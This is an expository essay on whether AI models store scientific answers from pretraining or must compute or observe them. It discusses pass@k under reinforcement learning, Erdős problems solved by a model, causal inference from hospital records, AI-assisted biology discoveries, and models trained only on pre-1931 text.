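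Pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls. Suppose a pretrained model faces two problems, A and B, and succeeds in 2% of its attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it solves A in 80% of its attempts and never solves B. Its average pass@1 rises from 2% to 40%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the pretrained model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A.

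The researchers found this pattern on every benchmark and in every model family they tried. The trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but the models they were trained from overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative questions, a pretrained model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more than its trained version at 128 attempts. For code and for questions about images, the starting models had already had some fine-tuning, but the result was the same. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

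They concluded that reinforcement learning of this kind makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and does not add new ones. The pretrained model could also solve almost all the problems that the trained model could solve on AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, so reinforcement learning mostly elicited existing ability. Distillation, which trains a model on long worked solutions written by a stronger model, did teach the model to solve new problems.

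Lucky guesses are a problem for this method on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would get a given question right at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions. On AIME, the pretrained model had at least one valid derivation for 5 of the 6 questions they could judge, and the trained model for 4 of 6. The samples are small, but the coding results support the same conclusion, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

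The language models in these comparisons had between 7 and 32 billion weights, and the researchers left open whether models trained with much more reinforcement learning would eventually surpass the pretrained model.

### One success in a thousand, or in a trillion

If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

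For p = 0.001 and k = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The same 63% chance takes about a trillion attempts if p is one in a trillion. At a hypothetical price of one cent per attempt:

| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts for a 63% chance | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | $10 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million | $10,000 |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 1 trillion | $10 billion |

A person with ten dollars can get the first answer out of the model if there is a way to recognize it among a thousand attempts. The last answer is latent only in the sense that the model gives it some probability, and a model with random weights does that for every possible text. If the vocabulary has 100,000 items and a proof takes 200 of them, random output produces that proof about once in 10^1000 attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that their pretrained models found correct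 answers within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which anyone can afford.

Picking out one right answer in a thousand takes about 10 bits of information, and picking out one in a trillion takes about 40. The checker supplies this information, since a model that could supply it would have given the right answer straight away. If a checker mistakenly accepts 1% of wrong answers, it accepts about ten wrong answers for every right one when one answer in a thousand is right, and about ten billion when one in a trillion is. Yue and colleagues had answer keys and test suites, whereas a supervisor facing a question beyond human ability might have neither.

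The claim that an answer "was in the base model" is therefore substantive only if it comes with a feasible number of attempts and a way to recognize success, and if a model without pretraining would need vastly more attempts on the same problem. Otherwise, the claim is equally true of a random network. In the working test given earlier, getting an answer takes roughly the computation for one attempt divided by p, the chance that an attempt succeeds. An answer with a very small p is thus computable at best, even if the model could in principle write it out in one reply.

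Reinforcement learning has a related limit. If a model solves a problem only once in a trillion attempts, it gets no rewards to learn from in any run that a developer could pay for. Training on easier problems can get around this. Suppose a problem needs four separate tricks, and the pretrained model finds each one independently in one attempt out of a thousand. It has every trick, but it finds all four together only once in a trillion attempts, so for practical purposes it does not have the solution. If a developer first trains it on problems that need only one trick, until it finds each trick half the time, it will solve the full problem about once in 16 attempts.

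*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base* (2026) argues, against Yue and colleagues, that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can take a model beyond its base. Yue and colleagues themselves suspect that the models they tested explored too little. AlphaZero had a built-in curriculum because it always played an opponent of its own strength. It could win some games even when it played almost at random, and its opponent improved along with it. An unproved theorem does not come with easier versions, so someone has to find or construct them.

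Their results are good evidence that short training runs on small models mostly bring out existing ability. AlphaZero is equally good evidence that reinforcement learning can create new ability, given enough computation and a steady supply of problems at the right difficulty. Neither study measured where the leading models of 2026 fall between these cases.

### Open problems in mathematics

No corpus contains the solution to an open problem, so a correct solution from a model is much better evidence of discovery than a high benchmark score, provided the problem really was open.

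In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant that he personally did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, which was useful, but the answers had already been published.

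Bloom later helped design a stricter test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports how five models did on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose the conjectures that seemed most difficult and interesting from 652 open problems. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It worked alone for up to 72 hours on a budget of $300, and could consult 476,000 mathematics papers but not the internet. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models solved none. A model might find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, so the scores may understate mathematical ability.

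Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, often with more money. In all, it solved five of the conjectures at least once:

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 |

This is pass@k with attempts that last for hours. No one else had solved Problem 74, but the model solved it in every attempt, at costs between $47 and $271. It had to compute the answer, but could do so reliably. On 56 of the other conjectures, it failed in all 172 attempts. Each conjecture got only two to five attempts, too few to show that any particular one was out of reach. A model that solves a problem half the time will still fail three times in a row in one case out of eight. Together, though, the 172 failures suggest an average success rate below about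 2% on these conjectures. The evaluation did not include the pretrained version of GPT-6 Astra, so these results do not show what the model could do before post-training.

Problem 1, from 1931, was probably the oldest of Erdős's open problems. The task is to choose n positive whole numbers so that no two different selections from them have the same sum, while keeping the largest number as small as possible. The powers of two 1, 2, 4, 8 work, but 3, 5, 6, 7 also work and have a smaller largest number. Erdős conjectured that the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. The best human construction had brought it down to about 22% of 2^n, and GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by proving that the fraction can be as small as anyone likes.

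The proof of problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, is short enough to outline. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and a tree is a connected graph with no closed loops. The 1962 conjecture is that every graph on n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 lines contains every tree on k points.

GPT-6 Astra's proof considers every possible ordering of the n points. In each ordering, it marks every point that a line joins to the first point. If the graph has m lines, there are 2m(n − 1)! marks in total, because either end of a line can come first and the other n − 1 points can then follow in any order. An argument by induction shows that a graph without the tree has at most (k − 2)n! marks. So for such a graph

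2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, and therefore m ≤ (k − 2)n/2

A graph with more lines than that must contain the tree. Mathematicians had proved many special cases over six decades. A reader can follow the counting step in minutes, but the successful attempt took 20 hours and cost $363. The length of an answer is therefore a poor guide to the search needed to find it, even for a model that has read the relevant literature.

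### Old methods and new ideas

Terence Tao, quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, places AI solutions on a spectrum. At one end, the model reproduces a solution already in the literature, as with GPT-5's ten problems. Further along, it applies or recombines known results in ways that can amount to legitimate research. Bloom thinks many of the Erdős problems that AI systems had solved earlier belong near the middle, because people had forgotten them until his website made them popular and their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. He makes an exception for three famous problems, including the unit distance conjecture that an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026.

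Even experts find it hard to tell a recombination of known ideas from a new one. Bloom chose the 68 conjectures because he expected their solutions to contain important new ideas, but Adamczewski and Bloom caution that a small change to a known method, which everyone had missed, may solve a famous problem. They judged the proof of problem 571 the most difficult of the five, and expect it will take some time to relate it to earlier work. Across repeated attempts, the model's six disproofs of problem 74 used three distinct arguments, and its four proofs of problem 126 also used three, which suggests that it was not reproducing a single text.

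Tests on unpublished results rule out recitation more directly. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) reports tests of several AI systems on ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research without publishing the proofs. Expert referees passed at least one submission on seven of the ten problems. The contributors' proofs were short, so these problems are probably easier than Bloom's.

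On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results OpenAI judged significant enough. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The 372 groups equal about 9% of the number of problems, but this only roughly indicates the success rate, since a group can cover several problems and OpenAI did not publish every result.

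Some of the claims have been checked more thoroughly than others. Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, but OpenAI has said that some of those without them may contain errors. A day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. None of the three had a Lean proof (Zvi, 2026, *New Math from OpenAI*). OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. An independent advisory group of mathematicians had advised OpenAI on how to release the results but had not endorsed them.

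The best independent evidence about the release comes from the Erdős problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures in Bloom's selection by October 29, and OpenAI's release accounted for many of those solutions. All 68 were open in August, so the release contained solutions to problems that an outside expert had already identified as difficult.

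Mathematicians' early reactions were divided. Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* quotes Alex Kontorovich, chair of mathematics at Rutgers University, on a result about the Riemann zeta function, a central object in the study of prime numbers. He thought a person who proved it would certainly win a Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. But the fixed procedure that produced most of the manuscripts did not produce this result, so it is weaker evidence of what the model does by default. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a contributor describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favorite problems and found it unintelligible. Both reactions could be right, because a proof can be correct and important before anyone understands it well enough to identify its new ideas.

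However original these solutions are, they do not support the view that pretraining alone had stored the answers. GPT-6 Astra spent between 5 and 84 hours on each successful attempt at the five Erdős problems. Pretraining probably supplied much of what the search used, including standard graph theory techniques and some sense of which to try. For later models trained on the proofs, these will be recorded answers.

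## Answers that depend on experiments nobody has run

The proof that GPT-6 Astra worked on for up to 84 hours required no new facts about the world, but many of the questions people most want a superhuman system to answer do. For example, existing observations may not settle whether an untested drug cures a disease.

### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose hospital records show that pneumonia patients who received a certain drug went home two days earlier, on average, than patients who did not. One hypothesis (H1) is that the drug speeds recovery. Another (H2) is that it does nothing, and that doctors tend to give it to patients who would have recovered quickly anyway. The doctors never wrote down why they chose it, and no other known fact bears on the question, so the two hypotheses predict the records equally well.

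Bayes' rule gives the probability of H1 in light of data D:

P(H1 | D) = P(D | H1) × P(H1) ÷ [P(D | H1) × P(H1) + P(D | H2) × P(H2)]

If H1 had a probability of 30% before anyone looked at the records, and the records have a probability of 2% under each hypothesis, then the probability of H1 after seeing them is 0.006 ÷ (0.006 + 0.014), which is still 30%. Another million records of the same kind would leave it at 30%, because P(D | H1) and P(D | H2) would shrink by the same factor.

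A randomized trial can separate the two, because doctors can't favor healthier patients when a coin toss decides who gets the drug. Suppose the trial has a 90% chance of showing faster recovery if the drug works and a 5% chance if it does nothing. Seeing faster recovery would then raise the probability of H1 from 30% to about 89%, and not seeing it would lower the probability to about 4%.

Two worlds could contain exactly the same texts even though H1 is true in one and H2 in the other. If developers in both worlds pretrain a model with the same procedure and the same random numbers, they get identical models. Any prompt or probe gets the same answer from both models, so a yes-or-no answer will be wrong in one of the worlds. Fine-tuning on labels from people who don't know whether the drug works doesn't help, because they would write the same labels in both worlds. More computation would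 help with factoring, but it doesn't help here because the texts contain no information about which hypothesis is true.

The best answer a supervisor could elicit is "30%". That would be useful because the supervisor would learn that the question needs a trial. If the supervisor insists on yes or no, the answer will be a guess.

Real hypotheses seldom fit all the data equally well, however. Suppose one hospital in the records ran out of the drug for a month. Its patients went without the drug that month regardless of how sick they were, so if they went home later than patients in the months before and after, the drug probably works. The records would then contain something close to an experiment that nobody had noticed. Weaker clues can also add up. If 25 independent clues are each 1.1 times as likely under H1 as under H2, together they favor H1 by about 11 to 1, which raises the probability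 of H1 from 30% to 82%. As with the jury, this depends on the clues being independent. If all 25 come from hospitals with the same prescribing habits, they may count for little more than one.

Establishing that a question needs new observations can take a lot of reasoning, because someone first has to search the existing data thoroughly. A superhuman model might be much better at that search than people are.

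### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei listed five things that would limit progress if intelligence were plentiful: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the intrinsic complexity of some systems, human constraints such as laws and trial requirements, and the laws of physics. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, so some experiments take a minimum time however clever the experimenter is. He illustrated the need for data with particle physics, where theorists have produced many ingenious theories but accelerators have not produced enough data to choose between them.

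The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on such limits in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that the harm from mistakes limits how fast experiments on people can go. They also think that trained people already do some tasks about as well as the available information allows. For example, they expect AI to do little better than such people at forecasting elections, because much of what decides an election is unpredictable.

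Silver and Sutton concluded that AI systems should learn from the consequences of their own actions. In one of their examples, an expert who reads a cake recipe can only predict how the cake will taste, so a model that learns from the expert's ratings cannot discover a recipe that the expert underrates. Someone who eats the cake supplies information that the expert didn't have.

The SciPredict test gives a rough idea of how much current science leaves open. Experts were almost always wrong about the results they thought nobody could predict without running the experiment. But the literature may have implied some of those results without anyone working them out.

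There are good reasons to think that people have overlooked a lot in existing data. Amodei's example is CRISPR, a bacterial immune system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Part of it had been known since the 1980s, but it took about another 25 years for anyone to realize that it could edit genes in general. Swanson also proposed a link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome without any new measurements. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that sequence databases double every four years and already hold billions of protein sequences. Software can sort these by features that researchers specify beforehand, but it misses other oddities. Human experts can spot those, but they cannot read billions of sequences.

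Better reasoning can also reduce the number of experiments. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. If the compounds don't interfere with one another, a chemist can instead mix half of them together, test the mixture, and learn which half contains the active one. Repeating this on the half that contains it finds the compound within ten tests. No plan based on yes-or-no tests can guarantee success in nine, because nine results distinguish at most 512 possibilities. A model that could narrow the search to 30 compounds would need only five tests. But if the literature leaves two compounds equally likely, someone still has to run a test to tell which one works.

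Running fewer experiments does not always produce an answer sooner. A trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes at least five years, unless researchers find an earlier sign, such as a change in the blood, that reliably predicts the outcome. Amodei expects AI to get around many limits with such substitutes over time, for instance by replacing some animal studies with laboratory tests. Researchers would still have to run experiments to show that each substitute works.

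### Islands that steal tails

In one case involving Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents that propose, criticize and rank hypotheses, researchers already had the experimental answer. The question concerned phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage holds its DNA in a shell called a capsid and usually has a tail that attaches to particular kinds of bacteria. Some bacteria carry stretches of DNA, called capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands, that produce their own capsids. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had wondered how these islands spread across bacterial species. Their experiments showed that the islands take tails from many different phages, which lets them enter more kinds of bacteria.

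Before the team published this, it put the question to Google's system. The system gave the same answer in two days, after the researchers had worked on the problem for ten years, according to Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days*. Penadés emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his research, and Google replied that it did not. The team had deliberately chosen a question it had already explored in the laboratory, which meant it could check the answer immediately, according to Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*.

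New Scientist then reported that the system had the same group's 2023 paper on how these islands steal phage tails, in a passage that a reader copied into the comments on Slashdot's *Google's AI 'Co-Scientist' Solved a 10-Year Superbug Problem in Two Days* (2025). When they published that paper, the researchers thought an island could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later found that it can also pick up loose tails outside cells. The system may have succeeded because it overlooked the supposed restriction that had held the researchers back. Penadés told New Scientist that "everything was already published, but in different bits".

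On that account, the hypothesis was an implied answer, a step or two from a published result. The team's ten years and the system's two days also covered different work, because the system started from the finding that islands steal tails, which the team had needed laboratory work to establish. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) describes the system as having "independently recapitulated" the discovery. This is fair for the unpublished experiments, but the system depended on the team's earlier ones.

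The laboratory also supplied the evidence that the hypothesis was true. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, the paper on the test, assesses the system's five highest-ranked hypotheses. The first matched the team's finding, and some of the five led to new research in the team's laboratories. A group without the unpublished results would have had only the system's ranking to help it choose among five ideas worth testing. One success is too few to show how far such a ranking can be trusted.

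### A pattern in virus DNA

Anthropic had its Claude agents search existing data for something new, with no known answer to compare against. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) reports a discovery among reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Laboratories use these enzymes widely, and some bacteria use them to defend against viruses.

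Anthropic's researchers asked for interesting, uncharacterized reverse transcriptases. About 950 agents searched public sequence databases for 21 hours and collected more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes. They then narrowed some 3,500 candidate systems to 20 (Goel, 2026, *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*). While reading raw phage DNA, one agent found evenly spaced repeats next to two genes, one for a reverse transcriptase and one for a protein of unknown function. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. The layout resembles CRISPR, which scientists also first noticed as odd repeats in bacterial DNA. Anthropic named the system ART.

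Yoon and colleagues traced the agent's recognition of the pattern to signals inside Mythos 5, a Claude model, that respond to repeated DNA. So training had given the model the ability to notice repeats, but the repeats were in the DNA that the agent looked up. The answer was not stored during pretraining, and a supervisor therefore could not have elicited it by asking the model about reverse transcriptases without giving it the sequences.

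Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* reports that a 2021 article in the *Journal of Virology* had already described part of the system, the reverse transcriptase in a giant phage called MarsHill and the stretch of DNA beside it. Anthropic then recognized the repeats in that stretch, connected them with the neighboring gene and proposed that the three belong together.

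The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that, a few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been sharing its work with Claude and that the new finding matched it. He says that he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year ago. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* adds that he had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript on the enzymes to Claude, and worries that Anthropic used them to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its molecular biology team has no access to them.

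If Mestre's drafts had reached the training data, ART would have been partly a recorded answer for Claude. The records of the agents' work show an agent finding the repeats by examining the DNA, which supports Anthropic, but they don't entirely rule out that something in training made this pattern seem worth flagging. The dispute is about credit and how much Claude did alone, and it hardly affects where the information came from. Mestre says his group had analyzed the same data, from a 2022 experiment, that Anthropic says its agents found by themselves. A Stanford team independently described a comparable but distinct system, as Amodei acknowledges. If several groups can find such systems in public data, anyone who examined the data closely enough could probably have found the pattern.

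Public data don't yet show what ART does. Anthropic's scientists, who ran all the laboratory experiments, found that the repeats produce a series of distinct short RNAs. They don't yet know whether the enzyme is active, whether it uses those RNAs, or how the system benefits the phage. Amodei told the UN Security Council that the finding was preliminary but "may constitute a new gene editing mechanism", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. ART's CRISPR-like layout fits that hypothesis, but it also fits others in which ART edits nothing. Experiments on the enzyme are needed to distinguish between them.

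### Designs that a laboratory tests

When tests are cheap, a laboratory can measure thousands of answers proposed by a model. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had designed binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target molecule, as many drugs do. The models produced 1,320 designs for 15 targets, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026). Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the designs. They found at least one working design for each of 14 targets, and 22% to 35% of the designs bound to their target, depending on the setup. Anthropic puts the typical rate in the field at 10% to 15%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts*.

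At those rates, finding one working binder takes three to five tests on average instead of seven to ten. However, the comparison is Anthropic's own, and researchers had already studied many of the targets extensively, which may have helped a model trained on their papers. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports success rates for individual targets ranging from 90% down to 0%. Most of the designs failed, so researchers still had to test them in the laboratory to find out which ones worked.

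Adaptyv Bio expects the next phase to be a loop in which an AI system designs molecules, sends them to an automated laboratory and learns from the results. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had already run such a loop, which they reported in February 2026. GPT-5 designed mixtures for producing a protein outside living cells, Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested them, and GPT-5 used the measurements to design the next batch. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds, and the best one cut the cost per gram of protein by 40% compared with the previous state of the art.

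The number of possible mixtures is far larger. Twenty ingredients with five possible amounts of each would give about 95 trillion. GPT-5 presumably used its knowledge of biochemistry to avoid most of the useless ones, and each round of measurements then guided the next. It is hard to say how much the knowledge and the measurements each contributed, and the result concerned a single protein. But 36,000 measurements are a lot of new information, and it seems unlikely that any prompt could have gotten the best mixture from GPT-5 before the first round.

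### From mathematics to medicine

Mathematics needs computation rather than observation. Anthropic notes in its protein report that AI discoveries have so far clustered in fields like mathematics, where people can verify results quickly. Programming is only partly similar, because computation can't determine whether customers will like a program, and developers usually find out by releasing it.

Some physics questions can be answered from what is already known, while others need new experiments. Given the planets' present positions and speeds, known laws predict their paths far into the future. But particle physicists have theories that agree on everything accelerators have measured so far. More computation can show where these theories differ, but not which one is right. Whether a model could have produced relativity or quantum theory from earlier texts is a separate question, because physicists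 had already made many of the puzzling measurements that those theories explained.

A single biology project often contains both kinds of question. In the search for ART, finding the pattern took no new observations, but explaining it will take several. Genetics is probably the field where models can do the most with existing data, because laboratories have sequenced far more DNA than anyone has examined. Protein design relies more on new tests, but a laboratory can run thousands of them.

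Clinical medicine depends most on new observations, which are slow and expensive to make. The existing literature often doesn't help predict how a patient will respond to treatment. Researchers have spent more than a decade trying to predict who will respond to metformin, a common diabetes drug. A 2011 paper reported a genetic variant that seemed to predict response, with a plausible mechanism and a successful replication in two groups of patients. But small differences in study design have led to entirely different conclusions, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Anthropic Predicts 4 Ways AI Will Advance Scientific Discovery*. A model trained on all these studies might work out which design was flawed, or it might find that none of them had measured what was needed.

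A promising laboratory result also doesn't show whether a drug will help patients. Google's co-scientist proposed existing drugs as treatments for acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer, and researchers tested some of them in vitro (outside a living body). *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that success in such tests supports only the narrow claim that the system produced candidates with laboratory support in settings guided by experts. Roughly nine in ten drug candidates that enter human trials never win approval, even though nearly all of them had encouraging laboratory or animal results. A model that picked out the successful tenth more often than drug companies do would save years of failed trials, but doctors would still have to give each drug to patients and wait for the results.

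## Testing models trained only on old texts

Researchers can train a model only on text from before a known discovery and see whether anyone can get the discovery out of it. The AI researcher Owain Evans calls such models vintage language models. By contrast, nobody can yet tell whether the medical literature implies which of today's drug candidates will work, because the trials that would settle it haven't been done.

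### General relativity from a library of 1911

In early 2026, Demis Hassabis, the CEO of Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and checking whether it could derive general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. He said a system able to do this would count as artificial general intelligence, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

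Hassabis's test does not limit how long the system may work. If the system derived general relativity after a month of calculation, the theory would have been computable from the texts available in 1911. For a supervisor to elicit the theory with a few labels, the model would also have to represent it already or be able to reach it in a short reply.

Pretraining probably would not store general relativity, because knowing the theory hardly helps predict text from before 1911. The main oddity it explains is a tiny excess in the turning of Mercury's orbit, about 43 arcseconds per century, and a model could memorize that number. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) makes a related argument. Newton's physics fitted the data extremely well, and astronomers had attributed Mercury's excess to an unseen planet called Vulcan. According to The Decoder's summary of the argument, *Language models can't spark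 scientific revolutions, but world models might*, a system that learns only from its prediction errors would have had no reason to rethink space and time.

One reason for Einstein to replace Newton's theory of gravity was already in print. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly over any distance, but according to special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, no influence can travel faster than light. Anyone who compared the two theories could find the conflict without new data. A model that reasons about what it has read might notice it too, even if pretraining never rewarded it for doing so.

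Zahavy thinks the hard part of general relativity was the leap to the right starting assumptions, and concedes that a language model could probably derive the theory if given them. Einstein made that leap in 1907, when he imagined that a person in free fall would not feel their own weight and concluded that gravity and acceleration look the same from the inside. He published the principle in German that year. A complete collection of texts up to 1911, Hassabis's cutoff, would include it, so by Zahavy's account a model trained on that collection would not have to do the hardest part. Testing the leap would require a cutoff before 1907.

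### What different discoveries needed

Texts available at the time already contained more of some old discoveries than of others. The talkie project, described below, lists Turing's paper and the xerography patent among its possible targets.

| Discovery | What earlier text supplied | What was missing | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special relativity (1905) | Maxwell's theory of light, failed attempts to detect the ether, most of the equations | A new reading of what the equations mean | Implied, or close to it |
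| General relativity (1915) | The equivalence of gravity and acceleration, the geometry of curved spaces | Years of mathematics | Computable |
| Turing's paper on computable numbers (1936) | The question whether a fixed procedure could decide every mathematical statement | A definition of computing, and a proof | Computable |
| Xerography (patent 1942) | Materials that conduct electricity only in light | Trials to find a process that works | Partly observation-dependent |
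| Expansion of the universe (1929) | Equations that allow no static universe filled with matter | Measurements of distant galaxies | Observation-dependent |

The theory of general relativity belongs under computable answers, but the question of whether it was true does not. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) notes that Mercury's orbit was a known discrepancy that the theory later explained, while the bending of starlight near the Sun was a new prediction, which astronomers first checked during an eclipse in 1919.

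*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) recounts that in 1917 Einstein found that his equations did not allow a static universe, and added a term so that they would. Hubble's measurements of 1929 showed that the universe is expanding. A model trained on text up to 1917 could in principle have worked out that Einstein's original equations required a changing universe, but it could not have determined from the equations alone whether to trust them without the added term.

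### talkie

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest vintage model they know of. They trained this 13-billion-weight model on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931, including newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. For comparison, they trained a modern twin on web text, with the same architecture and amount of training computation.

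They measured how poorly the old model predicted short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events, in bits per byte. A byte is roughly one letter, and a letter that the model gives a probability of one half adds one bit. The number of bits per byte rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off.

Descriptions of recent events might be harder to predict. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 2,344 events, with a modern model as a control. The modern model's surprise stayed roughly flat across three centuries, while the vintage models' surprise rose around their cutoffs. So the rise does reflect what is missing from the old models' training data. Some of it may only reflect unfamiliar words, since any sentence about a transistor will be surprising to a model whose training data never included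 the word. The test is better at showing that a cutoff mostly works than at showing what a model could have predicted.

Levine and colleagues also tested whether a model that knows nothing of digital computers can learn to write Python. They put a few example programs in the prompt and counted the problems that each model solved at least once in 100 attempts. The vintage models did far worse than modern ones, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct programs were single lines or small changes to an example. For the best of these, the prompt contained a function that moves each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the reverse. It copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. The researchers think this suggests some grasp of inverse functions, which seems reasonable, but a copy with one changed character could also turn up by luck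 in 100 attempts.

On standard tests, talkie scored below its modern twin on average. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap on knowledge questions, and the two models did about equally well at basic language and arithmetic. According to the notes accompanying talkie's code, the models' training texts differ in subject matter as well as date, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the cutoff.

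### Machina Mirabilis

For Machina Mirabilis (2026), Michael Hla trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion weights, on about 22 billion tokens from before 1900, then asked it to explain observations that led to modern physics. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) describes the project as an attempt at Hassabis's test. Hla's prompts state both the observations and the assumptions that fail to account for them. Hla himself has doubts about how much the answers prove.

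The prompts make it hard to tell what the model contributed. In the photoelectric effect, for example, light knocks electrons out of a metal. In 1902, Philipp Lenard found that brighter light of the same color frees more electrons but does not give each one more energy. A model that had read nothing after 1900 could not know this, so a prompt has to supply it. If the prompt adds that the mistake is treating light as a continuous wave, the main remaining alternative is that light comes in lumps. Physicists at the time had no such hint. If they held a thousand assumptions, any of which might have been wrong, telling them which one to drop would have given them about 10 bits of information, arguably the most valuable ones.

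*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) suggests that the choice of assumption can depend heavily on hindsight. The researchers gave a modern model with 20 billion weights two candidate explanations, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's ether theory, and asked which one was the reinterpretation. It chose correctly 87% of the time when the prompt named the episode, but only 48% of the time when they disguised the names (chance is 50%). The test covered only five episodes, two of them invented, so it is weak evidence about larger models. Still, it shows why disguising a famous problem for a modern model is a poor substitute for training a model only on old texts. If the modern model recognizes the episode, it may only be recalling the history, and if it doesn't, the disguise may have removed context it needs.

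### Later text and modern teachers

Levine and colleagues' own model had learned information from after its cutoff date, although they call vintage models "contamination-free by construction". An earlier version with 7 billion weights had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the laws of the New Deal, and the 13-billion version had also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. A modern introduction to an old book or a wrong date in a library catalog is enough to cause this.

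The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that talkie, when asked whether a second world war was coming, replied that it was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". The same 13-billion-weight model had picked up details of the Second World War. Its reply may only show what a writer in 1930 would probably have said.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues tried to measure leakage by asking several vintage models about historical events. The chat version of talkie showed some knowledge of 53.3% of the events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it (about 9 of 1,025). The low rate after the cutoff doesn't rule out leakage, because talkie also failed on nearly half of the events it should know, so it could have read about later events without being able to recall them.

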